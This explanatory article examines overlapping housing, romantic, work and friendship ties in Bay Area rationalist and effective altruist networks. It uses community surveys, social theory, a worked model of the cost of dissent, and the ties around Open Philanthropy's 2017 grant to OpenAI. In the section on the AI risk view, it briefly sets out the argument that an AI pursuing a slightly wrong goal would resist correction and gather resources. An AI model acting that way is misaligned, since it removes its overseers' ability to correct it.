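# Overlapping housing, romantic, work and friendship ties in Bay Area rationalist and effective altruist networks

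## Who belongs to these networks and how closely they are tied

Rationalists and effective altruists are two overlapping communities that formed online in the late 2000s and early 2010s. Many people in both believe that advanced artificial intelligence could kill or disempower humanity. Most members are scattered across the world and know each other mainly through their writing. In the San Francisco Bay Area, a much smaller group of people work for the same few organisations, apply to the same few funders, share houses and date one another. Sociologists call a tie between two people multiplex when it combines several such roles, for instance employer, housemate and friend.

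### How the two groups formed

The rationalist community grew around the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist who co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. Yudkowsky at first wanted to build superhuman AI as soon as possible, then came to think that a carelessly built one would be lethal. From 2006 he wrote several hundred essays, known as the Sequences, on probability, evidence and self-deception, first on the blog Overcoming Bias and from 2009 on the discussion site LessWrong. Most of them are about how to think rather than about AI, but AI was part of the motive. Yudkowsky thought people were dismissing the danger for bad reasons, and he wanted an audience that reasoned better. His serial novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* brought in many more readers. In LessWrong's 2024 user census, nearly ten years after the last chapter,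 57 of about 260 respondents said the novel had led them to the site, compared with 33 who came through a friend. The community's other widely read writer is the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten (until 2021, Slate Star Codex).

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. It began with philosophers in Oxford who pledged a tenth of their income to charity and former hedge fund analysts in New York who founded the charity evaluator GiveWell. Its early causes were mainly global health and poverty, but it drew on the same people as the rationalist movement almost from the start. In a 2014 survey of 813 effective altruists, 255 had first heard of EA through LessWrong, more than twice as many as had heard of it from a friend. The two groups never merged, and in the 2024 LessWrong census, 69 people said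 they belonged to EA, 81 said "sorta" and 115 said they did not.

Effective altruists became concerned with AI through an argument about scale. If the future could hold far more people than are alive today, even a small reduction in the chance of extinction may do more good than almost anything else. Supporters call this view longtermism. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument about extinction risk from AI to a wide audience, and large grants followed within a few years. Effective altruists have never been unanimous about longtermism. Rethink Priorities, the research organisation that runs the annual EA Survey, found in 2020 that more engaged respondents were more supportive of longtermist causes. So the people most likely to hold EA jobs are also the most likely to rank AI among their top priorities.

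Members had ordinary reasons to move to Berkeley, Oakland and San Francisco. Yudkowsky's institute was there, and so were the software jobs that many readers already held or wanted. GiveWell moved from New York to San Francisco in 2013, and the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic later set up in the same city. Once some members had moved, others followed partly to be near them, which did some harm to the groups they left. Asked in the 2023 LessWrong census what would keep people coming back to a local rationality class, one respondent cited the founder not moving to Berkeley.

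A handful of organisations recur in everything that follows:

- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is the Singularity Institute under the name it took in 2013, a Berkeley non-profit that long worked on the mathematics of safe AI and now argues for an international halt to the development of superhuman systems.
- The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which started in Berkeley in 2012, teaches reasoning techniques in workshops of several days.
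- LessWrong is still the community's main forum, and Lightcone Infrastructure is the non-profit that runs it, along with a conference campus in Berkeley.
- Leverage Research, which Geoff Anders founded in 2011, worked from the Bay Area for most of that decade on psychology and on how people might think and cooperate better.
- Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, distributes mainly the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, and has been the largest funder of work on AI risk in these circles.
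- The Long-Term Future Fund makes smaller grants, many of them to individuals.
- The Centre for Effective Altruism, which began in Oxford, runs the EA Global conferences and the EA Forum and employs a community health team that hears complaints about members' conduct.

### The AI risk view and the disagreements inside it

The AI risk view is the belief that advanced AI may kill or disempower humanity and that preventing this is among the most important work. The usual argument is that training shapes what a system does but gives the companies building it no reliable way to set its goals. A system that plans well and pursues a slightly wrong goal has reason to resist correction and gather resources, because both help with almost any goal. If the system is also better than people at science, persuasion and strategy, people may not get a chance to correct the mistake.

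Someone can accept all of that and still disagree sharply with the next person who accepts it. One subject of dispute is timelines, meaning a person's estimate of when AI as capable as humans, or more so, will arrive. The 2024 LessWrong census asked for the year of the "Singularity", a looser word for the point at which technology, usually superhuman AI, transforms everything. The organiser discarded answers in the past or beyond the year 3000, which left 193. The middle answer was 2040. A quarter of respondents said 2032 or earlier and a quarter said 2060 or later. (These answers date from the winter of 2024–25, and AI has moved fast enough since then that people's timelines have probably shortened.)

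Estimates of the danger varied even more. In the same census, 236 people gave a probability that a catastrophe from any cause would wipe out more than 90% of humanity before 2100. The median was 30%, but a quarter answered 10% or less and a quarter answered 65% or more. Someone at 10% and someone at 65% may both work on AI safety but agree on very little about what to do.

The third quarrel is over what to do. MIRI wants governments to stop the race. Other people in the same networks take jobs at the companies that are racing because they think careful people should be involved, and others put their hopes in regulation or technical research. Even insiders are unsure what the majority thinks. Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II*, put disputed questions to 14 researchers in alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals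 their makers intend, and then to readers of the EA Forum. They remarked that the people they had talked to had very different intuitions about where the alignment community stood.

Dissent means openly contradicting either the AI risk view itself or the version of it held by the people around the dissenter. A researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% is an alarmist in most offices but could be the sceptic in a Berkeley home where everyone else says 80%. Rejecting the view outright is a larger step than arguing for a date of 2060 rather than 2032, and there is no reason to expect both to have the same social consequences.

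### Friends, contacts and favours

The best figures on how many people members know come from the EA Survey, a voluntary online questionnaire. Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series* is based on 2,513 valid responses, and 1,580 of those respondents reported how many effective altruists they knew well enough to ask for a personal favour. About 26% said none, 25% said one or two, a quarter said three to six, 6% said seven to ten, and 18% said more than ten.

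Respondents who knew more than ten people they could ask for a favour came overwhelmingly from the most engaged part of the movement. Respondents rated their own engagement on a five-point scale, whose top level describes heavily involved people, "perhaps helping to lead an EA group or working at an EA-aligned organization". At that level, 60.7% knew more than ten such people, compared with 13.7% one level down and under 2% below that. The gap is partly built into the scale, since people with EA jobs have EA colleagues. The survey team has said that the effective altruists they speak to, who are mostly well connected, usually expect the numbers to be much higher.

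A favour is a weak test of friendship but a reasonable test of a professional contact. More than a quarter of the people who answered a separate 2019 question about barriers to deeper involvement named having no close friends in EA. Rethink Priorities found that 1,736 of the 2019 respondents, or 69%, were members of neither the EA Forum nor LessWrong, the sites where the movement's arguments take place.

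The survey team then dropped the favour question for lack of space, so there is no newer figure for comparison. Later surveys instead included a question about what had helped people to have an impact, which in EA usage means doing a large amount of good. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, personal contacts were the most common answer, named by 38.7% of respondents. They were also the most commonly reported source of harm to respondents' involvement in EA, at 13.2%, though 57.5% reported no harm from anything on the list. Rethink Priorities attributes both results to more people having been exposed to personal contacts than to the other items.

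By 2024 the figure for help was 42.3%, ahead of the 34.1% who named the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. It was 60.9% among highly engaged respondents (the top two levels of the scale) and 17.9% among the rest. The 2024 figure is only loosely comparable with the 2020 one, because the 2024 question covered only the past twelve months and allowed any number of answers. This does not affect the gap between the highly engaged and the rest. Less engaged respondents were also more likely to have made no valuable new connection in the past year through any of the listed channels (54.5%, against 12.6% of the highly engaged).

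An analysis of the 2019 survey estimated that it had reached about 40% of highly engaged effective altruists, based on comparing the number of respondents from several known groups with the actual size of those groups. The sample included 926 people at the top two levels of engagement, which implies about 2,315 worldwide, including some 1,140 at the highest level. The analysis put the number of people who were at least moderately active at 6,500, with a plausible range from under 5,000 to 10,000. Applying the favour percentages to these uncertain totals gives roughly 850 people worldwide with more than ten such contacts. Only some of them are in the Bay Area, and the figure excludes rationalists who do not count themselves as effective altruists.

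### Partners and housemates

The nearest equivalent for rationalists is the LessWrong census. The latest results on LessWrong's *Surveys* page, published in March 2025, are from the 2024 round, which had 279 respondents. The 2023 round had 558. Both surveys covered polyamory, which is having more than one romantic partner with everyone's knowledge and consent.

| Answer | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
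| Prefers polyamory | 91 of 543 (16.8%) | 56 of 274 (20.4%) |
| Has two or more partners now | 41 of 543 (7.6%) | 15 of 270 (5.6%) |
| Lives with roommates | 95 of 544 (17.5%) | 52 of 273 (19.0%) |
| Has dated someone met through LessWrong | 57 of 545 (10.5%) | 24 of 267 (9.0%) |
| Attends LessWrong meetups regularly | 77 of 546 (14.1%) | 44 of 269 (16.4%) |

Monogamy was the most common preference among LessWrong readers in both years, at 56% and 55%. Most of those who preferred polyamory had one partner or none at the time. The fifth who preferred it is not very far from figures for the wider population. In a 2021 sample of 3,438 single American adults, Amy Moors and colleagues found that about 17% would like to try polyamory and about 11% had done so. The questions differ, and more than half of LessWrong readers have a partner, so the comparison is imperfect, but the site's worldwide audience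 does not look wildly unusual.

Polyamory may be more common among people who take part in person. In *Polyamory is rational* (2019), Jacob Falkovich reported that 26% of those who had been to a rationalist meetup preferred polyamory, against 11% of those who never had. An anonymous Bay Area woman gave a similar impression in *Polyamory and dating in the EA community*, a post on the EA Forum. She is polyamorous and says that most effective altruists are not. In her experience, polyamory is more common among the most engaged, most common in the Bay Area, found in pockets in London and Oxford, and rare in the Global South. She had heard an estimate that perhaps 60% of Bay Area effective altruists were polyamorous, but that figure is hearsay. Her broader description is better evidence, since she had lived in some of these communities and checked her account with friends in others.

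Alexander's readership is much larger and more loosely connected than LessWrong's. *Highlights From The Comments On Polyamory* uses an earlier survey of his readers to compare 555 polyamorous men with 5,268 monogamous ones, so about one in ten of the men compared was polyamorous. The latest survey had 5,975 respondents, but *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025) gives no totals for polyamory or shared housing, and Alexander removed some of the questions about sex from the public data to protect respondents' anonymity. The community also has some dating services of its own. *Open Thread 183* announced an official matchmaker for rationalists, and the EA Forum author mentions a website where members tick the people they would like to date and learn only of mutual matches.

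The evidence on housing is the weakest part of the record. A group house here is a home shared by unrelated adults from the same community. The census offers "with roommates" as an answer but does not ask who the roommates are, so a student in an ordinary flat counts the same as a MIRI researcher living with five colleagues. A couple renting a room in a group house would probably tick "with partner/spouse" and not be counted as living with roommates. The 19% could therefore be too high or too low as a measure of communal living, and there is no way to tell which.

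Work ties are also limited to a minority of respondents. In 2024, 34 of 268 respondents said they had found a job or an employee through LessWrong, 12 of them more than once, while 217 said they never had. In the 2023 census, 73% of respondents said that meeting other members in person, apart from meetups, was not part of their everyday life, while 12% (66 people) said it was "all the time". If the data include people with the overlapping ties of the Bay Area, they are most likely among these 66.

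### Why opt-in surveys measure the core badly

These surveys are voluntary and open to anyone who sees the link. The LessWrong census had 3,083 respondents in 2016 and 279 in 2024. The organiser attributed the latest fall largely to having less time to advertise. In 2023, 91 respondents came through links on the chat service Discord. Because the sample depends so much on who posted the link and where, the rise from 16.8% to 20.4% in the share preferring polyamory may not reflect any real change.

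The EA Survey is larger, and its biases are better understood. Engaged members are more likely to hear of it and finish it, so its figures overstate how connected the average effective altruist is. Its analysts also warn that people with especially bad experiences of the community are less likely to respond, which limits what the survey can show about the harms of overlapping ties.

In a network of a few hundred people, a handful of survey answers can identify someone. The organiser of the 2023 LessWrong census joked that he talks to so many rationalists that he could recognise a respondent from a specific enough description of their gender. The census two editions later warned respondents that their karma, the score their posts and comments earn from other users' votes, might reveal who they were, and invited anyone above 15,000 to enter 15,000. One reader replied that he had been adding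 random noise to his. Prominent members have the most to lose from being recognised, and so the most reason to give imprecise answers or skip the questions about sex and money.

Even if everyone answered honestly, the sample would be too small for a reliable Bay Area estimate. Of the 2024 respondents, 135 lived in the United States. If 30 of them lived in the Bay Area and 60% of those said they were polyamorous, the true percentage could be anywhere from the low forties to the high seventies. That range also assumes the 30 were chosen at random, which they were not.

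The most serious limitation of this kind of questionnaire is that it counts individuals, while a multiplex tie exists between two people. The census can show that 34 respondents found work through the community and 24 found a partner there, but even a full cross-tabulation would not reveal whether anyone's partner had also hired them. To learn that, a researcher would have to ask each member on a list about their dealings with each of the others, and few people would want to answer such questions about their employer.

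Open Philanthropy came closest to sampling the core directly, with an invitation-only survey around 2020. It mostly invited people its staff and advisers already knew and thought likely to have careers of unusual altruistic value, so anyone its staff had lost touch with or never met was unlikely to be included. Open Philanthropy asked respondents at length about their lives and about particular organisations, and got about a tenth as many responses as that year's EA Survey.

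## How overlapping ties change the cost of leaving or disagreeing

Nobody has mapped who works for, lives with and dates whom in the Bay Area network, so the claim that overlapping ties make people slower to leave or disagree starts from theory developed in very different places. In *Natural Justice in Africa* (1964), the anthropologist Max Gluckman drew on cases he had heard in the courts of the Barotse, who farmed and fished on the upper Zambezi flood plain. Villagers raised children, grew food, worshipped and ran their politics with the same small set of relatives, so a breach in one activity upset the others. A man who failed in his duties to his brother might disrupt the harvest, and a quarrel over a cow could break up the group.

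In one case, three brothers left their uncle's village after his son seduced the wife of one of them and failed to pay the damages a court had set. The brothers said the uncle, who was the headman, had told them to go. The son then took over their gardens and fruit trees. Under Barotse law, anyone who left a village lost the right to work its land, so the judges ruled that the brothers could have their gardens back only if they returned to the village.

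### How one role affects another

The sociologist James Coleman (1988), in *Social Capital in the Creation of Human Capital*, credited Gluckman with distinguishing simplex relations, in which two people share one role, from multiplex relations, in which they share several. Coleman thought multiplex relations mattered because people can use what they have in one role to get something in another. He compared favours to credit slips. If a researcher's housemate is also her colleague and supported her through a bad year, he can collect at work, for instance by expecting her not to criticise his project in public, even if neither of them mentions the bad year.

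Overlapping ties are common. In the 1970s, Lois Verbrugge studied how often adults' friends were also their relatives, neighbours or colleagues. *Competing Loyalties, & Cross Cutting Ties* (2006), a short teaching essay on social theory, says that nearly all relationships in small-scale societies are multiplex, meaning that they combine several roles. It also notes that multiplex ties make people's motives hard to read. When a Tokyo industrialist puts his nephew in charge of the Paris branch, people suspect favouritism even if the nephew is brilliant. Similarly, if a grantee agrees with a funder who is also her partner, outsiders cannot tell how much weight to give her agreement. If she criticises him after they separate, outsiders may attribute the criticism to a grudge.

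Coleman's other main idea was closure, the degree to which a person's contacts also know each other. Suppose Anna deals with Ben and Carla. If Ben and Carla have never met, each has to respond alone when Anna does something they dislike. If they know each other, they can agree on what counts as acceptable and act together, or one can reward the other for confronting her. Closure and multiplexity often occur together but are separate properties. Two people can share four roles without having any mutual friends, and a choir can have complete closure even if its members meet only to sing.

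Coleman mostly saw closure as a good thing. Diamond merchants in New York would hand each other bags of stones, sometimes worth hundreds of thousands of dollars, to examine in private without formal insurance. They could do this because they lived in the same part of Brooklyn, attended the same synagogues and married into each other's families. A merchant who swapped a stone would have lost those ties. But Coleman acknowledged that strong norms also discourage innovation, including departures from custom that would benefit everyone. In rationalist and effective altruist networks, an unpopular but correct argument about AI would be such a departure.

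Coleman's best evidence that closure keeps people in place comes from schools. In a second article, *The Creation and Destruction of Social Capital* (1988), he compared dropout rates across more than a thousand American high schools. The rate in Catholic schools was less than a quarter of that in public schools and less than a third of that in other private schools. Other schools serving a single religious community did nearly as well, while Catholic pupils at public or other private schools mostly did not share the advantage. Coleman inferred that pupils stayed because their parents knew each other and could agree on rules. He acknowledged that this explanation went beyond his statistics, and families who choose a religious school differ from those who do not. If he was right, the closure that keeps teenagers from dropping out and regretting it could also keep adults in jobs they ought to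 leave.

### Leaving, disagreeing and reporting misconduct

Someone who resigns from an organisation loses her salary, and overlapping ties can add other losses even if nobody is angry with her. If her employer also holds the lease on her home, she has to find somewhere else to live. If her colleagues are also her friends, she has to decide whether to keep going to dinners where they talk about work she no longer does.

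A researcher who disputes her colleagues' AI timelines doesn't have to give anything up or accuse anyone. If the dispute harms her, it does so through what other people then think of her judgement. It may also help her, since rationalists admire a good objection and can reward it with karma. But a charity that exists to reduce AI risk has an ordinary reason not to employ someone who believes there is no such risk, even if its staff never see each other outside the office. So a dissenter who loses a job has not necessarily lost it because of overlapping ties.

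Reporting misconduct means naming a person who stands to lose a lot if others believe the report, and who therefore has a motive to deny it and retaliate. Mutual friends have to decide whom to believe, and may lose a friend either way. If the accused is also the complainant's employer or landlord, the relationship most likely to break is the one she depends on most. Retaliation against someone who reported misconduct is therefore weak evidence of how the same community would treat someone who doubts short AI timelines.

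In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of how members respond when an organisation gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or speak up, which he called voice. Hirschman thought that easy exit often weakens voice because the people who would have complained leave, which suggests that people in a network that is hard to leave should argue a lot. Political scientists who later turned his ideas into formal models reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that leaders have no reason to listen to members who cannot credibly threaten to leave. Others have replied that people who cannot leave have the strongest reason to organise, and that dense friendships help them do it. Housemates, for example, could punish a dissenter, but they could also agree to dissent together.

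The political scientist Brian Barry objected that Hirschman had merged two decisions, whether to leave and whether to speak up. A member can stay and argue, stay and keep quiet, leave quietly, or leave and publish a post about it. Where ties overlap, the same few people may be able to make both leaving and speaking up harder.

### A worked example

Suppose a researcher depends on relationships with an employer, a housemate, a close friend and a partner. Each relationship has a value of 10, and speaking out has a 0.1 probability of ending any given one.

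Suppose a woman has an employer, a housemate, a friend and a partner, values each tie at 10, and has a 0.1 chance of losing each. If four people fill these roles and decide independently, her expected loss is 4 × 10 × 0.1, or 4, and her chance of losing all four ties is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.0001. If one person fills all four roles, a quarrel in any role ends every tie, and the total chance of a quarrel is 0.1, her expected loss is 40 × 0.1, which is still 4. But her chance of losing all four ties is now 0.1, a thousand times higher.

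Losing these relationships together probably does more harm than the sum of losing each one separately. Someone who loses a job can lean on a partner, and someone who loses a partner can stay with a friend, but someone who loses all four relationships in a week has none of them to fall back on. Suppose harm grows with the square of the number of relationships lost, so that losing one does 100 units of harm and losing all four does 1,600. With four separate people, there is a 29% chance of losing exactly one, a 5% chance of losing two and a 0.4% chance of losing three, which gives an expected harm of 52. With one person in all four roles, there is a 10% chance of losing all four, and the expected harm is 160.

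| Who fills the four roles | Chance that each person breaks with her | Expected loss | Chance of losing anything | Chance of losing everything | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate people | 0.1 | 4 | 34% | 0.01% | 52 |
| One person | 0.1 | 4 | 10% | 10% | 160 |
| One person, more likely to break | 0.2 | 8 | 20% | 20% | 320 |
| One person, more forgiving | 0.0325 | 1.3 | 3.25% | 3.25% | 52 |

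Overlap alone raises the chance of losing everything at once, but not the average loss. It also raises the chance that she loses nothing, which is 90% if all her ties are with one person and 66% if they are spread across four. Whether overlap is worse for her depends on how harm is assumed to grow with the loss. If harm were proportional to the loss, the two arrangements would be equally bad. If the first break hurt most and later ones added little, she would be better off having all her ties with one person.

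Closure can raise the probability of a break, because an employer who would have ignored her opinion may take it more seriously after three mutual friends have complained about it. If the probability doubles to 0.2, expected harm also doubles, to 320. Closure also makes separate people more likely to act together. If *r* is the correlation between the four breaks (0 when they are independent, 1 when they always happen together) and the probability of each break stays at 0.1, expected harm is 52 + 108*r*. For four separate people who each hold one role but all talk to each other, a correlation of 0.5 gives an expected harm of 106, halfway between 52 for independent breaks and 160 for a single person holding all four roles.

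If savings and outside friendships can absorb the first 20 units of any loss, expected harm falls from 160 to 40 for the researcher who depends on one person, and from 52 to 0.4 for the one who depends on four. But a friend a researcher has not called for three years may not offer her a spare room, and a few years on a small non-profit salary can use up her savings. She can lose both protections simply because she enjoys her work and likes the people she lives with.

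In *Greedy Institutions* (1974), the sociologist Lewis Coser described organisations that demand a member's undivided loyalty, such as the Jesuits, Lenin's Bolsheviks and utopian communes. They rely on willing members rather than physical confinement, and they weaken ties that compete for a member's time and affection. Coser argued that communes had used both celibacy and free love to stop couples from becoming more loyal to each other than to the group. That argument does not carry over directly to Bay Area polyamory, which people take up for their own reasons. Coser's idea is more useful for asking whether a group leaves its members the time and money to keep up a life outside it.

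### When a close tie protects the dissenter

Close friends are often more forgiving than acquaintances, which the example so far leaves out. A friend who has lived with someone for five years knows how she argues and is less likely to take a blunt remark as an insult. If they fall out, he also loses a colleague, a housemate and a partner, just as she does.

If this makes the friend less likely to break with her, while four separate people would each still do so with probability 0.1, overlap can leave her better off. Her expected harm with one person is 1,600 times the chance of a break, which is below the figure of 52 for four separate people when that chance is below 0.0325. The close friend therefore has to be less than about a third as likely to end things as an acquaintance would be. That seems plausible for a mild disagreement between people who argue for pleasure. If only the average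 loss matters, any probability below 0.1 is enough.

People can also quarrel in one role without ending their other ties. A funder may turn down a friend's grant proposal and still come to her birthday party. In the example, this lowers *r* because the ties no longer all break together.

Gluckman saw multiplex ties as a reason for reconciliation. Since a quarrel could wreck so much, Barotse judges tried to repair the relationship as well as decide who was right. In the brothers' case, they scolded the headman for favouring his son, the son for the adultery, and the brothers for being ungenerous to their uncle. Then they sent the brothers home and threatened fines if the quarrelling resumed.

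A second case shows how much this depended on the court. A headman called Mahalihali wanted to stop his sisters and their sons from using the village's fish dams unless they moved into the village. One sister had left only because their father had expelled her over an accusation of sorcery. The law was on the headman's side, and several judges could do little more than urge him to be kind. The head of the court said that the dams belonged to the headman's title, but that the court would give the title to someone else if he was not generous with them. Appeals to family feeling had not moved Mahalihali, but the court could protect his relatives because it had the power to remove him. In a Berkeley group house, there may be nobody with that power over a housemate who controls the lease or the grant.

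The argument from mutual loss is also weaker when one side has many more ties than the other. A funder with fifty grantees can lose one and barely notice, even if the grantee loses almost everything.

How forgiving people are also depends on what someone has done. A close friend may be quite unlikely to end a relationship over a disagreement about AI timelines, but very likely to end it over a public accusation of abuse. The same friendship could therefore make it safer to disagree about AI while making it harder to report misconduct.

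### Evidence from workplaces and villages

Research on colleagues who are also friends or relatives does not clearly show which effect is stronger. *Multiplex exchange relations*, a 2010 review, concluded that surprisingly little was known about when and how overlapping ties affect a relationship. Methot, Parker and Hubbard (2024), in *Social Networks in the Work-Nonwork Borderland*, still described the results as equivocal. The studies they cite link overlapping ties to better job performance, stronger identification with the organisation and less unethical behaviour, but also to worse team performance and difficulty in changing roles, for example when a son takes over a family firm from his father. One study they cite found that such ties made it easier to get advice and differing perspectives, which suggests that overlapping ties do not simply silence people.

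Methot and colleagues note that researchers often ask about several kinds of tie but analyse each separately, without checking how many pairs of people have more than one kind. Researchers might, for example, credit a protégé's promotion to good mentoring without recording that the mentor and protégé were close friends.

The most detailed test of overlap is *Multiplexing in Networks and Diffusion* (Chandrasekhar, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2024), which used surveys from 143 villages with nearly 30,000 households in the Indian state of Karnataka. The surveys recorded who visited whom, who borrowed rice or kerosene, who gave advice and who helped with important decisions. Most pairs of these ties had a correlation above 0.5. Belonging to the same subcaste and living nearby, which researchers often use as stand-ins for relationships, had almost no correlation with these ties. Likewise, two people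 in Berkeley who both call themselves rationalists may have no ties to each other.

In 68 of the villages, researchers had told three or five randomly chosen people about a promotion. Anyone who phoned in could register for a chance to win cash or a mobile phone, so the number of calls indicated how far the news had spread. Chandrasekhar and colleagues measured each village's overlap as the average share of the possible kinds of tie that a household had with each household it knew. In villages with below-median overlap, starting with people one standard deviation more central in the village network led to about 5.2 extra calls per hundred households, compared with about 1.3 in villages with above-median overlap. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.022). Villages with more overlap also had fewer calls in general, but that result could easily be chance (p = 0.164). Overlap was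 not randomly assigned, so other differences between the villages could explain both findings.

The proposed explanation is that overlapping ties reduce people's chances of hearing something new. Suppose one villager in ten has heard the news, and each tie to such a person passes it on half the time. Someone with two ties to the same neighbour has a 7.5% chance of hearing it, compared with 9.75% for someone with one tie to each of two neighbours.

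But overlap can help when people need to hear something more than once before they act on it. With the same numbers, the chance of hearing the news twice is 2.5% from one neighbour with two ties and 0.25% from two neighbours with one tie each. Chandrasekhar and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, overlap speeds the spread of such ideas while they are rare and slows it once they are common, when most people need to hear them only once more.

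Scepticism about AI risk is probably rare in a Berkeley office, and probably takes more than one conversation to catch on. The model would then imply that overlapping ties help dissent spread, but it would be unwise to rely on this. The model gives two conversations with one friend the same weight as conversations with two different people, though most people find a second, independent sceptic more persuasive than the first one repeating himself. A larger problem is that the villagers risked nothing by mentioning a prize draw. The experiment measured how far news travels when people are happy to pass it on, whereas the worry about the Bay Area is that people may be reluctant to pass on dissent. The results probably apply best to harmless information such as job openings.

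Chandrasekhar and colleagues also found that households with more ties had less overlap, and that women's networks had more overlap than men's. The gender difference may arise because women there often move to their husband's village and have to rebuild their contacts from nothing. Someone who moves to Berkeley for a job in the community, and into a house her new colleagues found for her, is in a somewhat similar position. If the pattern holds in Berkeley, a newcomer who depends on a few people for housing, work and friendship has more to lose from one quarrel than a well-known figure with many friends.

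### What the mechanism predicts, and other reasons for silence

The economist Timur Kuran, in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), used the term preference falsification for misrepresenting one's real opinion under social pressure. The worked example suggests when overlapping ties would cause it. If speaking out is worth 100 to the researcher, she will speak when she depends on four separate people, because her expected harm is 52, but not when she depends on one person, because her expected harm is 160. Others who share her doubts then hear nobody voice them, conclude that dissent must be rare or dangerous, and keep quiet as well. Kuran argued that this kind of agreement can look solid for years and collapse quickly once a few people speak.

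If overlapping ties silence people in the Bay Area, members should express more scepticism in anonymous surveys than under their own names, and the gap should be widest among those with the most overlap. The same person should speak more freely after finding an independent income or another place to live. Overlap should have little effect on disputes over a few years' difference in AI timelines, because hardly anyone would end a friendship over them.

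The example also suggests that most dissenters would lose nothing and a few would lose almost everything. A survey in which nine out of ten dissenters reported no trouble would fit this pattern. An account of one dissenter losing almost everything would also fit, but it would not show how often that happens.

The simplest alternative explanation for silence is that people agree because they have read the same arguments and found them convincing. If so, their anonymous answers should match their public ones.

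People may also have agreed before they met. Many members moved to Berkeley because they were already worried about AI, and those who were never convinced had less reason to come. Kadushin (2012), writing about social networks in general, describes the difficulty of telling whether people grow alike because they mix or mix because they are alike. If sceptics also find it easy to leave and do so, the people who remain will agree with each other, and an observer could wrongly conclude that they agree because they have too much to lose by disagreeing. To separate these explanations, a researcher would need to know what members believed before they arrived and what those who left believed when they went.

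Deference to experts is hard to tell apart from fear of disagreeing. A junior researcher who privately thinks a catastrophe unlikely may notice that several people she respects expect one. She might conclude that they know something she does not and raise her estimate, or keep her doubts to herself until she understands their reasoning. This can be reasonable, and it would happen even if neither her housing nor her income depended on them. An anonymous survey that collected only her overall estimate could fail to separate her own reading of the arguments from her trust in other people's. A better survey would collect two estimates, one based on the arguments alone and one that takes her colleagues' views into account, and include a question about which she would be willing to share with colleagues at dinner.

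## Grants and jobs between housemates, partners and friends

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a non-profit AI laboratory less than two years old. The grant was to be paid at $10 million a year for three years. As part of the arrangement, Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director.

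Open Philanthropy (2017) disclosed the personal ties in two sentences near the end of its page on the grant to OpenAI. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was also engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

### Why Open Philanthropy wanted the partnership

Open Philanthropy expected more benefit from the partnership than from the money. It wanted to be close to an organisation trying to build transformative AI, roughly AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, fitted that description best, and that if such AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than groups working only on reducing risk. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and argue for alignment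 research, analysis of future policy problems and good basic research.

The two organisations disagreed at first. OpenAI stressed spreading AI widely, while Open Philanthropy thought it might be safer to keep some breakthroughs secret. By 2017 Open Philanthropy knew of no clear disagreement, though it expected some in future. It thought shared values and different starting assumptions would make discussion useful. It also expected communication to be easier because both were in San Francisco and "some informal relationships already exist" between their staff.

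Open Philanthropy had relied largely on its technical advisers when it decided that OpenAI and DeepMind were the best fit, and it consulted them again while considering the grant. Two of them worked at OpenAI. The grant page does not record whether those two gave an opinion on their own employer, so an outsider cannot tell how independent the advice was. Open Philanthropy also consulted other AI laboratories and safety organisations. OpenAI had first approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with the larger proposal.

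As in the case of the Tokyo industrialist's nephew, the ties make it hard for outsiders to judge the motive for the grant. None of this shows that it was a favour. Open Philanthropy was right that OpenAI would become extraordinarily important, and a funder with no friends there could have made the same grant.

### What became of the people in the house

A *Wall Street Journal* investigation by Keach Hagey and Berber Jin, republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima in 2026, traces these ties to a group house on San Francisco's Delano Avenue. Greg Brockman, an OpenAI founder, knew Daniela Amodei from the payments company Stripe and began spending time at the house. In 2015 he had tried and failed to recruit her brother, Dario, and another housemate for OpenAI's founding team. Dario joined in mid-2016, and Brockman later recruited Daniela, the year after she married Karnofsky. The couple were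 only engaged in March 2017, so she did not yet work at OpenAI when Open Philanthropy announced the grant.

Friends in the house also disagreed about AI. In early 2016, Brockman argued that AI's makers should tell the whole American public what was coming. Karnofsky and Dario Amodei thought it might be unwise to broadcast the most dramatic expectations, and Amodei preferred to tell the government first. Amodei still joined Brockman's laboratory, OpenAI, within months. Years later, Brockman came to see the argument as an early sign of a basic difference between OpenAI and the company Amodei went on to found. This is a single anecdote, but it fits the prediction that friends seldom break with each other over a mild disagreement.

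The later quarrels at OpenAI were about power and credit as well as safety. In early 2020, Sam Altman, the chief executive, accused the Amodeis of encouraging colleagues to send the board negative feedback about him, which they denied. Daniela Amodei's husband served on that board from 2017 to 2021. At the end of 2020, the Amodeis and nearly a dozen colleagues left and founded Anthropic. They kept many of their closest colleagues and stayed in the wider network of people worried about AI. A researcher who left alone because she no longer believed in AI risk could lose both her colleagues and that network.

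Christiano later founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center, according to Longterm Wiki. In November 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended $1.25 million for it over two years, according to the grant text copied in Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center*. The text includes no disclosure of personal relationships, but Open Philanthropy had by then stopped publishing such disclosures by default, so the omission doesn't show whether there were any.

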